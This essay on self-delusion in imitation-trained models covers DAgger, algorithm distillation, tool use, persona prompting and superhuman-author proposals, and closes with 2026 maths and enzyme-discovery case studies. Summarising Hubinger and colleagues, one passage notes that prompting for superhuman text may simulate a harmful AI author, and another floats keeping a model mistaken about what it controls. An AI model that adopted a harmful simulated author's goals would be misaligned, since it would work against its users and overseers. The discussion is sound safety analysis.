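| How often the expert is right | Signal error above which a wrong guess can last |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | about 14% |
| 80% | about 6% |
| 90% | about 3% |

The more reliable the expert, the more accurate the signal must be for the imitator to recover. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that the off-policy learner handled a wider range of signals when the expert made more mistakes.

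They also proved a general bound on the average gap between learner and expert over a very long run. Only persistent errors count for on-policy learners, but the bound for off-policy learners adds up all errors, including early ones, and in some problems the loss is that large. To match the expert, the on-policy learner needs clues that eventually reveal the hidden fact and mistakes it can recover from, and a doctor who gets one chance at a diagnosis has neither.

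The same pattern appeared with simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to run at a target speed that the expert could see, while the learner saw only whether the robot was running too fast or too slow. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made ordinary imitation worse, even though that history should have helped it work out the target speed. DAgger's performance did not decline sharply. Each comparison is based on four runs.

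Swamy and colleagues' guarantee also covers methods that don't require continued access to an expert. These methods let the learner act and adjust it until its overall behaviour matches the expert's, but they still need an environment or simulator for it to act in.

### Imitating learners instead of experts

Developers can also avoid the problem by having the model imitate, instead of an expert, a beginner who is still searching for the prize. The beginner has no private knowledge, so treating its own actions as the beginner's doesn't lead the model to false conclusions about where the prize is.

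Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran reinforcement-learning programs on many separate tasks and recorded everything each program did, from its first poor attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Because the actions get better over the course of a record, the transformer has to predict improvement to predict well. When given a new task, it improves by trial and error within its context while its weights stay fixed.

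One task was a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible goal. The player receives its own position but can find the goal only by getting a reward there. A second transformer, trained in the same way on expert runs alone, failed to explore in most of the games, as one would expect if the experts walked straight to the goal. The model trained on learning histories found the goal and went back to it. In a harder game with a hidden key and a hidden door, it came close to the best possible score, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible layouts. Laskin and colleagues also gave both models a record of mediocre play to start from. The expert-trained model stayed at about that level, while the model trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

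The learners had some information that these records leave out. In the dark-room games, 100 copies of the learning program played in parallel and shared what they learned, but each saved history shows the experience of only one copy. The missing information did no visible harm. The transformer learned in fewer steps than the program it imitated, perhaps because a wrong guess about the goal does little damage and the next reward corrects it.

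Cutting the history short can also create hidden information, since the learner retains information that is no longer in the model's context. Laskin and colleagues needed a context of two to four whole games for near-optimal learning. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) tested the effect of forgetting on a bandit task with 50 useful pulls, a stretch of meaningless ones, and then 50 more useful pulls. A model with a short context lost the early pulls and had to explore again. Their model, which compresses old experience into a fixed number of memory vectors, kept what it had learned even when the interruption was four times as long as in training.

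In the key-and-door game, two rival methods scored higher than Ma and colleagues' model. One needs the optimal action as a training label and the other needs a target return, so both depend on someone who already knows what good play looks like. A model that copies learners doesn't need such a person, but it inherits the learners' weaknesses. According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), collecting its data can mean training thousands of separate learners, and the model's ability to learn in context can fade as training continues.

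For language models, the nearest equivalents would be laboratory notebooks, debugging logs and other texts by people who were still looking for the answer. A finished paper usually leaves out the failed attempts, and its author already knew the result when writing it.

### Supplying the fact when the model is used

Even after such training, a model's first action can depend only on what is in its context. The simplest remedy is for the user to add the missing fact to the context. In the chest-pain example, attaching a scan that the model can read raises the average payoff from 0.58 to 1.

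When the user doesn't have the fact, a tool may be able to get it. A model connected to a search engine, a database or a laboratory can write a request and read the reply. Records of requests usually include the results, so a model that keeps writing after its request will write a plausible result and may then treat it as real. To prevent this, the software has to stop the model at the end of the request and insert the real reply. But a tool can only return what somebody recorded or can measure, and a web search won't find the stock trader's private feed.

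The model also has to use the tool at the right times. In the chest-pain example, let $p$ be the probability of heart disease given what the model has read. A diagnosis without the test is worth at best $\max(p, 1-p)$, and ordering the test is worth 0.9, so the test is worth ordering when $p$ is between 10% and 90%. A model that orders it for everyone wastes money on the clear cases. An instruction such as "ask if anything is missing" may lead the model to make more requests without making them depend on $p$.

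Training with rewards can teach the model when the test is worth ordering, but only if the model sometimes orders it during training. If the original records give the test a probability of zero, developers will have to add examples of doctors ordering it.

A user who can't retrain the model can ask it to simulate an expert who also lacks the test results. For example, the prompt "A cardiologist is reading this referral letter, and nobody has done any tests yet" describes an expert with the same information as the model, while "You are a world-class cardiologist" doesn't specify what the cardiologist has seen.

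The benefit depends on how well the description picks out the right records. If a fraction $w$ of the simulated doctors haven't seen the scan, the average payoff is

$$0.9\,w + 0.58\,(1-w)$$

In the mixed records described earlier, $w$ was 0.4 and the payoff was about 0.71. A description that raised $w$ to 0.9 would increase the payoff to about 0.87 without giving the model any information about the patient. The rest of the gain comes from the test, so the model must actually be able to order one.

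### Does a larger model solve the problem?

Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model and more data of the same kind won't help. This is clearly right for the padlock, where the model has only the experts' games to learn from, but it is less clear for a language model trained on much of the web.

Two hospitals illustrate the pessimistic case. Doctors at one write their notes after seeing the scan and are right 95% of the time, while doctors at the other write before seeing it and are right 60% of the time. If the notes look the same and each hospital supplies half of them, the best estimate of a note's accuracy is 77.5%, which is wrong for both hospitals. Adding more notes from either one only moves the average. A model that learns only by watching has no data on what happens when it acts, so a simulated doctor is like a third hospital that supplied no notes and where a diagnosis of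 heart disease is right 30% of the time.

Real notes seldom look exactly the same, though. A larger model can use headings, phrasing and dates to identify which hospital a note came from. Its training text also explains how hospitals work, including that radiologists look at scans before they write reports. The model can't infer from the prize-or-frog records whether the expert knew where the prize was, but it could from a sentence elsewhere in its training text. People learn most of what they know about causes from reading, without repeating the experiments, and a language model might do the same. The training text may even include accounts of how language models make things up.

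This reply is convincing about what a model could know, but less so about what it will do. Even if a base model can explain why a guessed diagnosis proves nothing, it has been trained to continue a cardiologist's report as the cardiologist would. Its understanding affects the continuation only if something in the context shows that the writer hadn't seen the patient's scan. Training a model on the results of its own actions directly pushes it to apply what it knows. Developers already train assistants partly on the assistants' own outputs, so the pessimistic argument is stronger for base models.

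Making a model larger can therefore help with the false belief and with noticing that something is missing, but it can't supply a fact that left no trace in the training data or the context. With the ten fixed switches in place, a model that understood its situation perfectly would open the padlock on its first try at the other five in one game out of 32, like any other player without the code. In the other games, it would keep flipping switches until the lock opened.

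## What follows for proposals to get superhuman work by simulating superhuman authors?

Some researchers hope that a sequence predictor can produce better research than anyone has yet done, by predicting what better researchers would write. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues developed this idea most fully in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, published in January 2023. They treat a language model as a simulator of authors and the world around them, since what people write depends on what has happened to them. A user describes a world in which good research gets done, and the model predicts what people in that world would write.

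The main example in these proposals is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A user might ask a model to predict the contents of the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, in 2050. Or the prompt might show a researcher starting a project, and the model would predict the outcome a year later. One suggestion is to predict the work of researchers who survive a nuclear war and then have a long time before anyone builds another powerful AI.

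Hubinger and colleagues expect careful prompting to bring out human-level and slightly superhuman abilities, up to what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They don't expect the method to work beyond that, but they hope it would be enough to help align the next, stronger models.

A user might ask for a paper from 2050, the work of a team that had far more time, or the report of an experiment that nobody has run. The paper from 2050 could rely on long reasoning and new experiments as well as existing knowledge, so it makes more sense to sort its contents by what they rely on than to accept or reject the whole request.

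| What the text contains | Can a prompt deliver it? |
| --- | --- |
| Facts that different authors have already recorded | Yes, if the model learned them and the prompt brings them out |
| Conclusions that follow from recorded facts | Possibly, if the model can work them out and predicts an author who gets there |
| Results of new measurements | No, the model can only forecast them |
| Chance events between now and 2050 | No, the model can only forecast them |

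### The experiment that nobody has run

A model prompted to write the report of a large clinical trial that hasn't happened has no information about how the patients would respond beyond what its context and training data reveal about the drug. It will still fill in the number of patients, the size of the effect and a confidence interval, just as the simulated radiologist gives the size of an unseen lesion.

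The request can also distort the forecast. Suppose that 20% of such drugs work, and that researchers publish 90% of the trials that succeed and 30% of those that fail. Successes then make up 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, of published trials. The user's prompt conditions on publication, even though nobody has published a trial of this drug. A model that predicts published papers perfectly will therefore generate a paper reporting success 43% of the time, although the drug has a 20% chance of working.

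Simulating the trial many times doesn't help. If each simulated report gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, a routine analysis of 100 reports would give a standard error of 0.5 points, even though nobody has treated any patients. Combining the reports only gives a more precise estimate of the model's forecast.

Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit. They compare a model's training data to the output of a set of cameras and note that the model gives no access to information that could never have reached the cameras. They also note that a prompt can add only observations, not facts. If a user writes that three laboratories replicated the trial, the model will predict a document that fits that statement.

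Existing theory determines the results of some experiments, and a model that has learned the theory can derive them. For other experiments, a user can ask the model directly for the probability of success. The answer may be useful, and it is clearly an estimate rather than a measurement.

### Five more years of work

More time lets a team run more experiments, which a prompt can't replace, and do more thinking, which a model might be able to do. Factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, needs no experiments, because the number completely determines its factors. But a model prompted with "after five years of computation, the team announced these factors" still has to find them. If it can't, it will probably write two long, plausible-looking numbers, which a reader can show are wrong by multiplying them.

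Hubinger and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helps a predictor in two ways. It makes the predicted author look like a good reasoner, and it divides a hard prediction into easier ones, which gives the model more computation. A prompt that jumps from the start of a project to its final paper loses the second benefit, because the model has to predict within one paper what took the imagined team years to work out.

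The model also has to predict an author who succeeds. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a sensible prediction of what a real article with this title would contain. When they added "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) to the title, the model wrote an announcement of a full solution and described what the report would cover. They say they couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at the problem.

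A future date may not produce a better author either, because the model may predict what someone today would write under that date. Hubinger and colleagues asked another GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, though it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. If a model predicts only present-day authors, it won't use a skill that none of them has, even if the model has that skill.

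They propose two remedies. Developers could train the model on texts in the order people wrote them, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. Or developers could label every training text with its date and web address, so that users could put a future date in the prompt in the same format. Either might produce a real attempt at a forecast, but neither would add any observations made after the training data ended.

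### Pooling many authors

A model can surpass every author in its training data without any new experiments. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al.) defines this as scoring higher than the best single expert who produced the data, and reports two chess models that did so.

If all the experts face the same positions equally often, a model that samples moves in proportion to its probabilities provably can't outscore the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. For the model to do better, sampling has to favour the most probable move, and that move has to be better on average than the best expert's choice.

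The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, favouring the most probable move raised the chance of winning, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points. In some positions the gain was more than 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The experts also have to make different mistakes from one another. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of players rated up to 1500, which may explain why the model trained on their games showed no gain. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't have the same relation to one rated 2000. A majority vote can remove random mistakes, but it can't supply an idea that few of the voters had. Zhang and colleagues say their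 results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

Abreu and colleagues describe two further ways for a model to surpass its sources. The first relies on people writing mostly about what they know. For two authors $a$ and $b$, let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be their expected scores on a question $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ and $g(b \mid x)$ be the probabilities that each of them wrote the text. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both authors only if

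$$E\big[(r_a - r_b)\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

so the better author on a question also has to be the likelier one to have written about it. When both authors have the same average score, this condition is also sufficient.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text on their own field. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each author scores 60%, while a model that samples from the mixture scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

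A persona prompt can undo this gain. If the prompt presents the lawyer as the author of every answer, and the model simulates the lawyer faithfully, its accuracy on cryptography falls to 30%. The pooled answers are better than any one person's because the model can use everyone's knowledge. Simulating a single brilliant author may therefore be a poor way to get superhuman work, unless the simulated author knows everything the others know.

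The second way is to combine facts that no single author knew together. One author might know who founded a company, and another where that founder was born. Abreu and colleagues tested language models on questions that require joining two invented facts, where no simulated expert knew both. A model can answer if it has learned a general way to join facts, and they argue that this is more likely when joining facts is simpler than memorising every answer. But a research result may depend on a much longer chain of facts.

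The training data also contains no author who knows everything, so the model may infer another explanation for the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a good title for an April Fools' joke. A model prompted with that title might therefore write the joke.

The simulated author might also be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would have come from exceptional human players, but one in 2022 would almost certainly have come from a machine. If AI systems write 1% of the papers in a field, but each of their papers is a thousand times as likely as a human's to solve the field's hardest problem, about 91% of the solutions come from AI. Asking for superhuman text therefore raises the probability that the simulated author is an AI, possibly one that intends harm, which Hubinger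 and colleagues count among the main dangers of their proposal. They recommend asking for no more ability than the model has, by making the request gradually more ambitious and stopping when the output no longer improves.

### Long projects

Self-delusion is a bigger problem over a five-year project than in a single answer, because each simulated finding can shape the work that follows. Suppose a compound has a 20% chance of working, and a laboratory test gives the right result 90% of the time. If someone really runs the test and it comes out positive, the probability that the compound works rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. A model writing the notebook of a simulated researcher will invent a positive result 26% of the time. If it treats that result as real, its estimate also rises to 69% even though the true chance is still 20%, and its researcher may spend the next four years developing the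 compound.

Averaged over all the results $r$ that the model might invent, its probabilities for the hidden fact $\theta$ end where they began:

$$\sum_r P(r \mid c)\, P(\theta \mid r, c) = P(\theta \mid c)$$

The simulated researcher can become much more confident during a run, but the user would be no closer to knowing whether the compound works, even after a thousand runs.

A project in pure mathematics is safer in this respect. An invented lemma can be false and ruin everything built on it, but the model or a reader can check its proof, whereas rereading the notebook is not enough to check an invented test result.

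Long projects also suffer from predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its next step as if a typical author would carry out the later ones. Suppose an ambitious approach requires 20 difficult steps, and a typical author completes each with probability 0.8. Only about 1% (0.8²⁰) of authors who try it succeed. A modest approach produces a publishable result 10% of the time. If authors try both equally often and the user asks for a publishable result, the model chooses the modest approach almost nine times as often as the ambitious one. Yet a model that could complete each step with probability 0.99 would succeed with the ambitious approach 82% of the time.

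### Where should superhuman ability appear?

Douglas and colleagues predict from these two failures that even large models will fall short when no prompt picks out competent agents, or when the agents they imitate relied on information the models can't access. They expect both limitations to fade as developers train a model further on its own outputs.

This implies that superhuman ability should appear first in tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the context contains everything relevant and developers can check the model's attempts. The claim that the limitations fade needs qualifying, because in Douglas and colleagues' own padlock game, retraining removed most of the delusion but hardly helped the model open locks.

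They also suggest that these limits could be useful, because developers could steer a powerful model away from dangerous plans by choosing training data that leave it mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could complete. They haven't tested this, and according to their theory, further training on the model's actions would undo the effect.

One objection is that simulating a superhuman author is an outdated way of getting ability out of a model. An experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* attributes the result to advances in reinforcement learning and to heavy computation while the model was answering, not to a persona. Tools also give a model new information, which no persona can do.

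The objection seems right about where recent gains came from, although OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, so outsiders can't measure what each part contributed. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model acquired in pre-training. If so, reinforcement learning is a much stronger form of elicitation than a prompt. If not, reinforcement learning can also teach skills that no author in the training data had. Either way, a developer who wants proofs can reward correct ones without having to describe the mathematician who would have found them.

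The limit on new measurements remains in both cases. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to run an experiment or to report that it hasn't, but it can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Mathematics in 2026

First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, comes close to a direct test of whether a model can derive what only experts knew. Eleven mathematicians chose ten research problems from their own unpublished work and had solutions that the model had never received. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, none of the problems had appeared online. Unlike a patient's scan, these solutions followed from accepted mathematics, so the model could in principle derive them.

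OpenAI first claimed that an internal model had solved six of the ten problems, then withdrew one and said that at least five were likely correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented results on unsolved problems where there had been no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

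A much larger release followed on 6 October, and this time OpenAI said how many problems the model had attempted. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the number at roughly 4,000. The 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, or about one group for every eleven problems attempted. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

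Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A Lean check doesn't establish that a result is new or important. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

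Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI confirmed the results. However, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group hasn't endorsed them and that many have not been independently verified. The second account is safer to rely on until mathematicians have examined the proofs.

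If even a modest share of the proofs hold up, a model has reached conclusions that no author in its training data had published. That would fit the sorting of requests above, because all of these results follow from known mathematics. It would also go beyond what *Transcendence* showed, since a majority vote can't produce a proof that none of the voters had.

The release doesn't show whether simulating a superhuman mathematician contributed to the results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Engadget reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. To test this, researchers with access to the model could give it new open problems with no persona, with the persona of an ordinary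 mathematician, and with the persona of a mathematician from 2050, using the same amount of computation each time.

### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered an enzyme system with repeated stretches of DNA like those in the gene-editing system CRISPR. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

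The agents got their information about these viruses from the database, so they didn't have to imagine a biologist who had seen it. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and the system's function is still unknown. A model prompted to write a paper from 2050 about the enzyme would probably have described a function, but the description would have been a guess.

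The origin of the idea is less clear. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, as The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a second protein as parts of a larger system. But a University of Copenhagen researcher doubts that Claude made the discovery independently. He says that his team had been sharing its work on the system with Claude, and that the announced finding matched that work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

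Anthropic's account and his are both compatible with the information argument. Either the agents found the pattern in the DNA database, or the Copenhagen team's findings reached the model and it repeated or extended them. In the second case, the model would have passed on hidden information that an expert had given it, but because the finished text looks the same in both cases, a reader who knew nothing of the conversations would have credited it with a discovery.

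The DNA data alone may well have been enough. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a team at Stanford University independently described a similar but distinct system. Anthropic could test whether the data was enough by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team began sharing its work. If that model found the same repeats, the conversations weren't necessary. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that they were, because an older model might be worse at searching DNA.
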